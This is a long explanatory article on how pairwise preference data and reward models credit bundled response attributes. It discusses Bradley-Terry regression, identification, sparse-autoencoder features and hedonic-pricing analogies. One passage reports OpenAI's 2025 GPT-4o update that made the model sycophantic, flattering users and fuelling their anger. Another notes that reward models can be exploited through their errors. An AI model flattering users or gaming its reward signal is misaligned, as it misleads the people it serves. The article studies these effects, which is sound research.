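# What pairwise preference data rewards when response attributes come bundled

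## What would it mean to say that a preference dataset rewards an attribute?

Each record in a pairwise preference dataset holds a prompt, two candidate responses (usually written by language models) and a mark for the response that a rater chose. Developers use these records to train language models to give answers that people like. Researchers also use them to find out which attributes of a response the raters liked, such as accuracy, length, warmth or tidy formatting. But raters choose between whole responses, and attributes tend to come bundled, since a more accurate answer is often longer and better laid out as well. Researchers can regress the choices on measured attributes, but whether this recovers the value that raters place on each attribute depends partly on what "value" means. Saying that a dataset "rewards" an attribute can mean at least three things, and each requires a different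 kind of evidence.

### From a comparison to a score

A rater sees a prompt, which they have often just typed themselves, and two answers side by side. Some interfaces ask only for a choice, some allow a tie, and others ask how strong the preference is. Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an eight-point scale from early work at the AI company Anthropic, but the researchers reduced the ratings to a binary signal before training on them. Lambert also notes that the chosen response need not be correct. If both answers are wrong, the rater picks the less bad one.

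The standard statistical account of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a number, its reward r, and assumes that the probability of a rater choosing response A over response B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it fails to happen. Taking the logarithm of the odds turns the formula into a subtraction:

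log-odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B)

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can determine only the differences between rewards. This is one of several limits on what comparisons reveal about a reward function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that economists have long used the same formula, which they call the binary logit model.

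If the reward is a weighted sum of attributes, the log-odds that A is preferred to B equal the sum, over all attributes, of each attribute's weight times the difference between A and B on that attribute. An attribute's weight is therefore the change in the log-odds when A's value on that attribute rises by one unit and everything else stays fixed. In practice, a researcher needs a measured stand-in for each attribute, called a feature, such as word count for length. Fitting the model is then a logistic regression of the choices on feature differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

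Log-odds are awkward to read, so many studies restate a weight as a win-rate change, in percentage points of the probability that the rater chooses the response. From an even start, a weight of 0.2 lifts that probability to 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)), or about 55%, and a weight of 0.8 lifts it to about 69%. The same weight moves the probability less when the response was already likely to win:

| Starting probability | After adding 0.2 to the log-odds | After adding 0.8 to the log-odds |
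|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 69% |
| 80% | 83% | 90% |
| 95% | 96% | 98% |

When the two responses start out about equally likely to win, dividing the weight by four gives a fair approximation of the change in win rate. Two studies can therefore find the same weight but report different win-rate changes because the pairs in one were less evenly matched.

A reward model applies the same equation to raw text. Developers take a pretrained language model, swap its output layer for one that produces a single number, and adjust the parameters until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones. For each pair, the quantity that training minimises is

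loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

which is close to zero when the chosen response scores far higher and grows as the order reverses. Nobody tells the reward model about accuracy or length. It works from an internal representation of the text with thousands of dimensions (4,096 in LLaMA 7B, a small open model, according to Liu and colleagues).

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then uses those scores to train a language model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Developers include the penalty because optimisation without it tends to find responses that score well through the reward model's errors.

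The Bradley-Terry model is itself an approximation. If raters favour A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting the model in such cases still has a definite target, which is the set of Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The fitted scores then depend on which comparisons were collected as well as on the raters.

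### One choice, several explanations

Liu and colleagues reproduce a record from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. The models were asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered with only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, in two full sentences, and added that political positions change and that it is wise to check recent sources. The rater chose GPT-4's answer.

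That answer was also correct, since Zuma had left office in 2018. But it was 31 words longer than the other answer, was written as prose instead of a bare name, and included a caveat. The rater may have cared only about the facts. A rater who knew nothing about South African politics and preferred fuller replies would have made the same choice, as would one who found the caveat irritating but minded the error more.

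Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not show which attribute raters reward. Suppose thousands of pairs each compare an accurate, long, formatted response with an inaccurate, short, plain one, and raters choose the first 73% of the time. The log-odds are then about 1, and the Bradley-Terry equation requires only that the three weights add up to 1. A weight of 1 on accuracy and 0 on the rest fits perfectly. So does a weight of 1 on formatting alone, or 1.5 on accuracy and −0.5 on length, which would describe raters who dislike long answers.

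People resolve this sort of ambiguity with background knowledge. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. An observer guesses that small classes mattered and that alphabetical order did not. The standard Bradley-Terry model for training language models has no such knowledge built in, so it treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause.

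Econometricians would say that the sum of the three weights is identified but the separate weights are not. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines a quantity as identified if the model's assumptions and unlimited data of the available kind would together determine it uniquely. Collecting more records of the same kind therefore reduces sampling error but does not fix a failure of identification.

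In Lewbel's example of success, a coin flip decides who gets a treatment. Because the flip is unrelated to anything else about the people in the study, the average outcome among the treated minus the average among the untreated is the average effect of the treatment. The equivalent for preference data would be to flip a coin to decide whether a response gets headings, change nothing else, and compare how often raters choose responses with and without them. Without random assignment, a regression needs at least some pairs that include responses without the usual combination of attributes, such as short accurate answers and long inaccurate ones. Having all the relevant combinations in the data, including rare ones, is called overlap.

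### The three distributions behind a dataset

Which combinations appear depends on how people built the dataset. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, write the probability of a record as a product of three terms:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(two responses, given the prompt) × Pr(choice, given the prompt and responses)

The prompt distribution covers what people asked, the response distribution covers what the models offered them, and the label distribution covers how raters chose. Only the label distribution describes the raters' preferences, and it depends on who the raters were. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, pooling many people's choices yields a single score that reflects a particular way of aggregating them, set partly by the sampling scheme and the loss function, rather than a neutral "human preference".

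The response distribution limits what anyone can learn from preference data. If the two responses in every pair are either both secular or both traditional in outlook, the choices carry no information about which outlook the raters favour. Movva and colleagues call the features that vary within pairs a dataset's measurable preferences, and the features that predict the choice its expressed preferences. Raters for PRISM and a newer dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the responses they compared varied in different ways. PRISM's responses came independently from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, a single model was asked for four responses with diverse values, and those differ in substance, for instance in whether they bring up environmental concerns.

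The same holds for the losing response in each pair. It may come from the model in training, an earlier version of it, a generator set up to produce bad answers, or a human writer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, observes that the choice of source determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. If every rejected response is gibberish, the preference data will provide little information about tone.

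### Three meanings of "reward"

Suppose raters care only about accuracy, and the accurate responses in their dataset usually have headings. Headings will then predict the raters' choices, even though adding headings to a response would not change any of them. A reward model trained on this data may or may not score responses higher for having headings, depending on what it learned. The answer to "Does this dataset reward headings?" therefore depends on whether the question is about prediction, the effect of adding headings, or the reward model's scores.

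Preference records alone can show which attributes predict the choice, given enough records and a reasonable measure of each attribute. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between answers from two models, Movva and colleagues found that Markdown-style formatting (headings, lists, bold type) was associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher, with length held constant. They did not pick that feature in advance but found it using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a text's numerical representation as a few active features. They caution that they cannot be sure such features affect people's preferences, only that they correlate with what raters chose.

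An attribute weight seems to measure how choices would change if one attribute changed and the rest stayed the same, which is a causal effect. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains how correlation differs from causal effect in reward models, and the same logic applies to people. Suppose we want to measure how much a score depends on positive sentiment, in data where the negative responses also contain more typos. The difference between the average scores of the positive and negative responses mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of typos, "even in the infinite data limit". The effect of sentiment alone is the average difference in score between two versions of the same response that differ only in sentiment, but ordinary data doesn't include both versions. The effect may also depend on the starting point, since removing an attribute from responses that have it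 can matter more or less than adding it to responses that lack it.

The most direct evidence that an attribute affects preferences comes from editing responses to change only that attribute, or from assigning the attribute at random. Observational data can replace such an experiment only under certain assumptions. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives a sufficient set. The measured attributes must capture everything about the text that affects the choice, every combination of those attributes must have some chance of appearing, and no unrecorded trait of the raters may influence both which pairs they see and which responses they prefer. The last condition easily fails when raters write their own prompts. A regression coefficient can be interpreted causally to the extent that these assumptions hold.

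**What will a model trained on the data be rewarded for?** During RLHF, the reward is the score that a reward model gives. Movva and colleagues remark that a feature need not be causal for a model to learn it, so the reward model can favour features that did not influence the raters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show this in an experiment using UltraFeedback, a collection of responses with separate scores for several qualities. They labelled pairs by a rule that gave one quarter of the weight to truthfulness and three quarters to following instructions, then trained reward models on the text and the labels, varying how strongly the two qualities were correlated. On new pairs like the training ones, the reward models picked the right response 69.3% of the time with no correlation in training and 67.6% with a correlation of 0.9. On pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed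 instructions better, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63. Unlimited data would have separated the two qualities, since the correlation was never perfect, but the reward models did not separate them well with the data available.

Evidence on this question has to come from the trained model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tests a reward model by adding a behaviour to the lower-scoring response, removing it from the higher-scoring one, and having the same model score both again. If the scores move in the expected directions, the reward model is sensitive to that behaviour, whatever the raters thought of it. The last step, from scores to the finished language model's behaviour, is harder to check from outside. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert calls the link from data to behaviour "largely unaudited", because companies keep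 their feedback data and training methods private.

In one case that did become public, OpenAI released an update on 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, as its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's statement that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". Users were rating single responses, not choosing between two, but their votes also bundled attributes together, because a thumbs-up for a useful answer was also a thumbs-up for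 its agreeable tone.

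## How are attribute values read off preference data by regression?

Before regressing choices on attributes, researchers have to decide which attributes to measure. They wrote the list by hand in early studies and later used a language model or a sparse autoencoder to find attributes in the data. These tools can find attributes that nobody thought to look for, but researchers then have to work out what each feature measures.

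### From hand-picked features to written principles

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, listed 13 features they expected raters to care about, including helpfulness, factuality, readability and faults such as repetition. They had a language model score every response on each feature, subtracted one response's scores from the other's, and fitted a single logistic regression using all the differences together. This estimates each feature's weight with the other features held fixed.

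On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of choices between assistant replies, the largest weights went to helpfulness (0.246), sufficient detail (0.235) and factuality (0.187) when GPT-3.5 scored the features. When Flan-T5-XL scored them, a feature about attention to context had the largest weight (0.420), and helpfulness dropped out of the top three. The raters' choices were the same both times, and only the feature scoring changed.

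The weights are also hard to interpret because "helpful" means nearly the same as "preferred". With helpfulness in the regression, the weight on factuality measures only what factuality adds among responses that the scoring model rates equally helpful. If raters like factual responses because these help them more, much of the value of factuality will appear in the weight on helpfulness. Go and colleagues mainly wanted to build a more robust reward model, not to explain the raters' preferences, and they suggested that language models could discover the features as well as score them.

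*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) presents a method of that kind. In constitutional AI, a language model gives feedback according to a written list of principles. The inverse problem is to find a list that would reproduce existing feedback. Given one pair of responses and the rater's choice, a language model proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and uses a language model to apply each of these to the comparisons. It discards principles that seldom apply or that do not help to reproduce the choices. A language model then tries to predict the raters' choices from the final list.

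In 5,115 comparisons from LMArena, a principle favouring overly long responses applied to 97% of pairs and agreed with the rater in 57% of those. A principle favouring numbered lists applied to 46% and agreed in 62% of those. Each agreement rate is calculated without controlling for other attributes, so if long responses tend to contain lists, the two rates partly measure the same thing. Findeis and colleagues say that they cannot tell whether raters used the principles, and that several lists of principles may explain the data equally well.

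A list of principles also has no weights, so it does not settle whether a principle favouring accuracy should win over one favouring brevity when they conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this matters by applying the same principles in different ways. A language model given the whole list agreed with a majority vote of the principles on only 73% of new pairs. It also matched the raters more often than the vote did (64.5% against 60.7%), but some of that success may come from what it had already learned about people's preferences rather than from the list. A regression avoids the lack of weights by expressing the trade-offs as numbers.

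### Discovering features with a sparse autoencoder

Movva and colleagues find features without asking a language model to guess the raters' reasons. They analysed seven datasets after removing prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions. Correctness might have dominated the choices on those prompts, and their text representations are unlikely to capture correctness. We can therefore learn little from their estimates about how much raters value accuracy.

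The method starts from text embeddings. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and the researchers subtract response B's list from response A's. The result reflects how the two responses differ, but the individual numbers have no readable meaning. A sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild this difference from a small set of directions:

embedding of A − embedding of B ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

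Each d is a direction that is fixed across the dataset, and each z is the value of one feature for one pair. On average only about four of the 32 values are non-zero, so the autoencoder has to learn directions along which many pairs differ. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B has more. The researchers train a new autoencoder for each dataset, without using the raters' choices.

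At this point a feature is only a column of numbers and needs a name. The researchers take five pairs with large values and ask GPT-5 what distinguishes the two responses. They repeat this with different examples to get five candidate names. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then reads 300 other pairs in which the feature is active and marks which response fits the name better, or neither. The name's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. The researchers keep the best of the five names, and drop the feature if the correlation is not statistically significant after correcting for testing many features.

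On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, though with 300 pairs and 32 features, passing requires a correlation of only about 0.18. Mean fidelity was 0.33, so the marks account for about 11% of the variation in a feature's values. Fidelity is low partly because a three-way mark is being compared with a continuous quantity, but a name is still only a rough guide to what a feature measures. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions incomplete and advise users to read examples before drawing conclusions. Simpler ways of splitting up the embeddings did worse. Principal components, the directions of greatest variation, had a mean fidelity of 0.13, and fewer than five of the 32 passed.

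### One feature and length

The last step is a logistic regression for each feature that passed:

log-odds of A over B = α + β × (value of the feature) + γ × (words in A − words in B)

The equation includes one feature, with weight β, and the length difference, but none of the other discovered features. The researchers fit the equation separately for each feature. Each weight therefore describes how the choice varies with one feature among responses of similar length, without adjusting for other attributes that vary with that feature.

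| Dataset | Feature | Win-rate change (points) | Share of pairs where active |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold) | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions | +36 | 24% |
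| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |

These win-rate changes come from a version of the regression that uses only the feature's sign and drops pairs in which the feature is zero. Each change is A's chance of winning when A has more of the attribute minus A's chance when B has more. It is therefore about twice the difference between 50% and the win rate of the response with more of the attribute. For two responses of equal length, +19 points means the one with more Markdown wins about 59.5% of the time and the other about 40.5%. The −31 points for refusals means a refusal wins about a third of the time.

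Each figure is also an average over raters. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could let the weight on prose vary from person to person. They estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs to lists, although the average across the dataset strongly favors lists. Averages differ between datasets, and for some features even the sign changes.

Leaving out the other features can produce large errors when attributes come bundled. Suppose that raters care only about directness, and that the more direct response wins 73.1% of the time, which is a weight of 1. In 95 of every 100 pairs the direct response also has the headings, and in the other five the indirect response has them. The response with headings will then win

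0.95 × 73.1% + 0.05 × 26.9% = 70.8%

of the time. Regressions with one feature each would report +46 points for directness and +42 for headings, even though headings influence nobody. With enough data, a regression containing both features would give headings a weight of zero.

Movva and colleagues checked one such case. LMArena voters tend to reject responses that avoid sexual content, but these responses are often refusals, which voters also reject. The effect persisted when the researchers controlled for the refusal feature, and it did not change when they removed every pair in which either response refused (8.8% of the data). So voters' dislike of refusals does not fully explain the effect, although other correlated attributes still could.

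They also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, using regressions with ten features at once. With the other nine features and length held fixed, 43 of the 50 autoencoder features were statistically significant, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. Most of the leading features therefore carry some information that the others do not. But a feature can stay significant even if its weight shrinks a lot when the others are added, and the published win-rate changes come from regressions with one feature each.

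### What predictive accuracy can and cannot confirm

Movva and colleagues tested whether the features capture what matters to raters by using them to predict the raters' choices. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair that A won than to a randomly chosen pair that B won. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For comparison, they trained a reward model on the full text.

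| Dataset | AUC, autoencoder features | AUC, reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

This is a good result for so few features, at least outside HH-RLHF. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, a 2025 forerunner of the method, had found that five to ten concepts account for much of what embeddings can predict about raters' choices.

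However, the test does not check the published weights. The predictions come from a single regression on all the autoencoder's features, including those whose names failed the fidelity check. The published weights come from separate regressions, so they could be badly wrong without lowering the AUC.

Even if the weights had come from the same regression, good predictions would not show that the weights were right. In the example with headings, a model that used only directness would pick the winner 73.1% of the time, and one that used only headings would pick it 70.8%. The second model misidentifies what raters value but is only 2.3 percentage points less accurate, because the two attributes favor different responses in only five pairs out of 100. When attributes come bundled, few pairs can distinguish one explanation from another, so those pairs have little effect on accuracy averaged over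 all pairs.

Clifford and colleagues found something similar with real data. They improved Inverse Constitutional AI by discarding weak principles early and rewriting marginal ones. The new lists of principles were noticeably different, and in one case a more varied set replaced a single dominant cluster of similar principles. But the average accuracy of a language model using the lists rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%.

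On HH-RLHF, the features miss 70% of the predictable signal, measured against the reward model. Movva and colleagues suggest that part of the missing signal may be whether a response is correct for its particular prompt. If an attribute that the features miss is correlated with one that they capture, the captured feature's weight will include some of the missed attribute's effect.

Movva and colleagues do not claim that their features cause raters' choices, and the sustainability result is a good example of why. Sustainability scored −34 points, but 75% of Community Alignment's raters place themselves in the political centre or on the left, which makes hostility to environmental concerns a less likely explanation. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability usually had little to do with the request. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the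 losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand. Raters may have been rejecting off-topic answers, and the regression had no separate feature for relevance to the prompt.

### Applying the method to LLM judges

The same method can describe the choices of language models, which developers increasingly use in place of human raters. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, combined 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM, and had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between the responses in each pair. They used one autoencoder with 32 features for all three judges and the original human raters, and 18 of its features passed the fidelity check.

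The humans and the judges chose between the same responses, so differences in the estimates cannot come from differences in the texts. Claude and GPT-5.1 were about six points less favourable than humans to responses that fulfilled harmful or inappropriate requests. All three judges leaned towards responses built around concrete structures and measurable processes, while humans leaned slightly against them. On legal questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 was about 16 points more favourable than Reddit users to responses that stuck to clarifying facts and formal procedures and did not suggest lawsuits or surveillance equipment.

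But the comparison does not show which part of a bundle the humans and judges disagree about. The paper describes its win-rate changes as holding other features constant, yet the formula in its appendix contains only one feature and the length difference, as in the original method. In the paper's analysis of self-preference, for example, GPT-5.1 favoured responses from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than humans did, so it may favour text similar to its own. However, in about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI response and humans did not, the feature for harmful requests was also active, so GPT-5.1 may have been reacting to how the responses handled those requests rather than to their style.

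The features also left much of the judges' behaviour unexplained, predicting the judges' choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66. When Wedgwood and colleagues trained a small neural network on those choices and took 32 features from its last hidden layer, AUC rose to between 0.81 and 0.84, but at most six of the 32 had a name that passed the check. Some of the improvement may reflect judgements that depend on the prompt, because the network took the prompts as well as the responses as input and could combine them in non-linear ways.

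### Are the discovered features real attributes?

An attribute weight means little if the feature does not match its description. Some published lists suggest that this happens. On Reddit, a feature described as giving a long, detailed explanation or a personal anecdote has a win-rate change of +29 points, while one described as giving detailed, multi-sentence responses with explanations has −10. The two features must differ in some way that is missing from their descriptions. When Movva and colleagues asked three machine learning researchers to assess 47 leading features, the majority found every description clear, but they were judging only the wording and not whether it fitted the feature.

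How a name is interpreted also depends on who reads it. Clifford and colleagues had several language models apply the same written principles. When two models agreed that a principle applied to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured only about 73% of the time. The same model agreed with itself across repeated runs about 81% of the time. So even if GPT-5-mini approves a name, another model or a person may understand it differently.

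A feature can also miss many instances of its own attribute. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, studied an autoencoder trained on a language model's internal activity. For each feature, they collected texts that activated it, had another model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated it. Most features did well, but of 1,347 that seemed highly interpretable, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts and 23 to a fifth or fewer. People who compared the missed texts with the originals rated 79% indistinguishable, so poor imitation does not explain most of the failures.

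The fidelity check in preference studies cannot detect this problem, because it uses only pairs in which the feature is active. The win-rate regressions also drop the inactive pairs. If the refusal feature responds only to blunt refusals, for example, the −31 points don't measure the effect of polite ones.

Bundling can also enter before the regression, when the autoencoder learns its features. The autoencoder has to describe each pair with a few active features, and if two attributes nearly always occur together, one merged feature can replace two separate ones. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows a related effect. An autoencoder with fewer features than there are real attributes in the data mixes parts of correlated attributes together, and the mixing gets worse as the number of features shrinks. The experiments used toy models and language model activations,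 but the same conditions probably hold for an autoencoder with 32 features trained on whole responses. A regression then cannot separate the attributes, because no feature measures either of them alone.

The choice of 32 features is a judgement. Movva and colleagues found that larger autoencoders did not predict choices any better and produced a higher proportion of redundant features. On Community Alignment, though, going from 32 to 128 features raised the number of distinct, well-described ones from 24 to 72.

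Different training runs on the same data can also produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting point of an autoencoder with 131,000 features, and just 30% of the features reappeared. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest values were less consistent than an older type, and the autoencoder used for preference data is closely related to them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a partly reassuring explanation: the features that reappear carry most of the predictive signal, and those that do not still tend to lie within the same region of the representation across runs. The runs often seem to find the same information but divide it into different features.

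For prediction, the split makes no difference, but it does for attribute weights. Suppose that one run finds a feature z₁ for directness and another, z₂, for headings, and that raters care only about directness. A second run might instead find z₁ + z₂, for responses that are direct and have headings, and z₁ − z₂, for responses that are direct and lack them. Since

1 × z₁ + 0 × z₂ = 0.5 × (z₁ + z₂) + 0.5 × (z₁ − z₂)

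a regression on both features predicts exactly the same choices in either case. The first run gives weights of 1 and 0, and the second gives 0.5 and 0.5.

More data helps, but an autoencoder needs more of it to learn stable features than to perform well overall. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). In one configuration, training on 5 million tokens came close to the full version's reconstruction quality, but only 2% of the features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. These autoencoders had thousands of features, so the percentages may not apply to one with 32. Ghosh and colleagues recommend that studies of individual features test explicitly whether those features reappear.

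Movva and colleagues ran such a test on HH-RLHF by training two autoencoders from different starting points and matching the features whose descriptions were most similar. They report that a typical feature had a close counterpart. But one of their published matches pairs responses that question the user's motives with responses that ask questions or express confusion, and raters might well feel differently about the two.

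## What does hedonic pricing teach about valuing the parts of a bundle?

Economists studied bundled attributes long before anyone collected preference data for AI. A house buyer pays one price for floor area, location, a quiet street and a sound roof, and cannot buy any of them separately. Hedonic regression explains such a price by the characteristics of the good, and economists have argued for fifty years over what its coefficients mean. Some of the problems they found also affect regressions on preference data, but others come from prices and markets, which rating tasks don't have.

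### Implicit prices

In the simplest version, a researcher collects records of house sales and fits an equation such as

price = 40,000 + 2,000 × (floor area in m²) + 15,000 × (bathrooms) − 3,000 × (km to the centre)

If two houses differ only by one bathroom and their prices differ by $15,000, economists call that $15,000 the implicit price of a bathroom. Statistical agencies use regressions that estimate implicit prices to work out how much of a price rise is inflation and how much reflects better products.

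Researchers traditionally listed product characteristics by hand. *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI* (2023) instead uses a deep neural network to extract each product's features and relate them to its price. This resembles the move from hand-picked attributes to sparse autoencoders in research on preference data. However, a price index mainly needs accurate price predictions, so being able to name the features matters less than it does in preference research.

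Hedonic pricing theory treats goods as bundles of characteristics. In 1966 the economist Kelvin Lancaster proposed that people want the characteristics of goods rather than the goods themselves, and combine goods to get the mix they want. Sherwin Rosen's *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets* (1974) keeps the focus on characteristics but assumes that buyers can't split goods up and recombine the parts. Two six-foot cars can't replace a twelve-foot car, for example, because nobody can drive both at once. If buyers could split and recombine cars freely, trading would remove any difference in the price per foot. Since they can't, an extra foot may cost more on a long car than on a short one, and the price function can curve.

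### What the slope of the price function measures

Rosen considers a buyer with income y who buys one house with characteristics z₁, …, zₙ at price p(z) and spends the rest of the income on other things. The buyer chooses the characteristics to maximise

U(y − p(z), z₁, …, zₙ)

where U is utility and the first term, x = y − p(z), is the money left over. Take floor area, z₁. A little more of it adds utility at the rate ∂U/∂z₁, but paying for it removes utility at the rate (∂U/∂x) × (∂p/∂z₁). At the best choice the gain and the loss are equal, or the buyer would do better with a slightly larger or smaller house. Rearranging gives

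∂p/∂z₁ = (∂U/∂z₁) / (∂U/∂x)

The left side is the slope of the price function, which is the extra price of a little more floor area. The right side is the buyer's marginal willingness to pay, which is the other spending the buyer would give up for that extra area. A researcher who has estimated the price function can therefore calculate each buyer's marginal willingness to pay at the house they bought. Averaging the slopes over all purchases gives the market's average marginal willingness to pay.

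The equality holds only at the chosen house. Suppose houses differ only in floor area, and a house of z square metres costs 100 + 0.01z² thousand dollars. The slope is then 0.02z thousand dollars per square metre. One family buys 100 square metres for $200,000, where the slope is $2,000 per square metre. Another buys 150 square metres for $325,000, where the slope is $3,000.

The first family would pay no more than the $125,000 difference in price for the other family's extra 50 square metres, since otherwise it would have bought the larger house. If each additional square metre is worth less to the family than the one before, as Rosen assumes, it would pay less than 50 × $2,000, or $100,000. The sales records do not narrow the range any further.

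Sellers shape the price function too. Each buyer has a curve showing what they would pay for houses of different sizes, and each builder has a curve showing what they would accept. Rosen shows that the price function touches each curve at a single point, where a buyer and a seller meet. He writes that such a function "reveals nothing about the underlying members that generate it", with two exceptions. The price function matches the buyers' common value curve if all buyers are alike, and the sellers' common offer curve if all sellers are alike, in which case price differences reflect costs.

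### Why a second regression can add nothing

Many policy questions involve changes too large to value from the price function's slope at one point, so economists want the whole demand curve for an attribute. Rosen proposed estimating it in two steps. The researcher first fits the price function and computes its slope at each buyer's house, then regresses those slopes on the amount of the attribute bought and on buyer traits such as income and age. A matching equation is estimated for sellers.

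Brown and Rosen (Harvey Rosen, a different economist) warned of pitfalls in this procedure in *On the Estimation of Structural Hedonic Price Models* (1982). The example above shows the main one. Every buyer's computed slope is exactly 0.02 times their floor area. A regression of the slopes on floor area and income will therefore fit perfectly, with a weight of 0.02 on floor area and zero on income, whatever the buyers' tastes. The positive weight would seem to mean that people value extra space more as they get more of it, which is the opposite of a normal demand curve.

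This happens because the researcher calculated people's marginal willingness to pay from the price function instead of observing it, so the second regression only recovers the curvature of the price function.

A similar problem arises in preference research. Suppose a researcher trains a reward model on raters' choices, scores many new responses with it, and regresses the scores on attributes. The researcher can keep shrinking the standard errors by scoring more responses. But the scores come from a function of the text that the model has already learned, so more scores only make the regression a more precise description of that function and add no information about the raters.

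### Sorting, and the reply from nonlinearity

The second regression has another problem, even when its variables are not exact functions of each other. Some families value space more than others for reasons that surveys don't record, and they buy larger houses. This unrecorded taste is part of the regression's error term, so floor area is correlated with the error, which biases the estimated weight on floor area.

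Economists usually deal with this by finding an instrument, a variable that changes how much people buy but is unrelated to their tastes. Builders' costs, which look like a natural candidate, are correlated with buyers' tastes because the buyers who care most about space end up dealing with the builders who can supply it most cheaply. Dennis Epple and Timothy Bartik each raised this objection in 1987, and *Identification and Estimation of Hedonic Models* (Ekeland, Heckman and Nesheim, 2003) reviews it.

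A common response is to use several markets. If similar families in two cities face different price functions, their purchases provide more than one point on the same demand curve. This works only if people with the same recorded traits have the same tastes in both cities.

Ekeland and colleagues argue that one market can be enough. Brown and Rosen's result depends on the slope of the price function being a straight line, as it was in the example. In Jan Tinbergen's 1956 model, the slope is straight because preferences and costs are quadratic and the characteristics of buyers and sellers are normally distributed. Ekeland and colleagues replaced each normal distribution with a mixture of two, putting 90% of the weight on the first, and the slope was no longer straight. They also prove that straight slopes are exceptional, meaning that any model with a straight slope has other models arbitrarily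 close to it with curved slopes.

A curved slope helps because its shape generally differs from the shape of buyers' marginal values, which supplies the missing information. The curve also lets researchers use nonlinear functions of buyers' recorded traits as instruments. The proof covers goods with one attribute and assumes that unrecorded tastes are unrelated to recorded traits. Ekeland and colleagues set aside missing attributes. Their result also concerns what unlimited data would determine, so a researcher with an ordinary sample may learn little if the slope is only slightly curved, much as one learns little from preference data when two attributes almost always occur together.

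### How a clean air law changed an estimate

Even the first regression can give badly wrong estimates if it leaves out attributes that matter to buyers. For example, places with busy economies may have both dirtier air and more expensive houses, so a comparison across places can make it look as if buyers like pollution.

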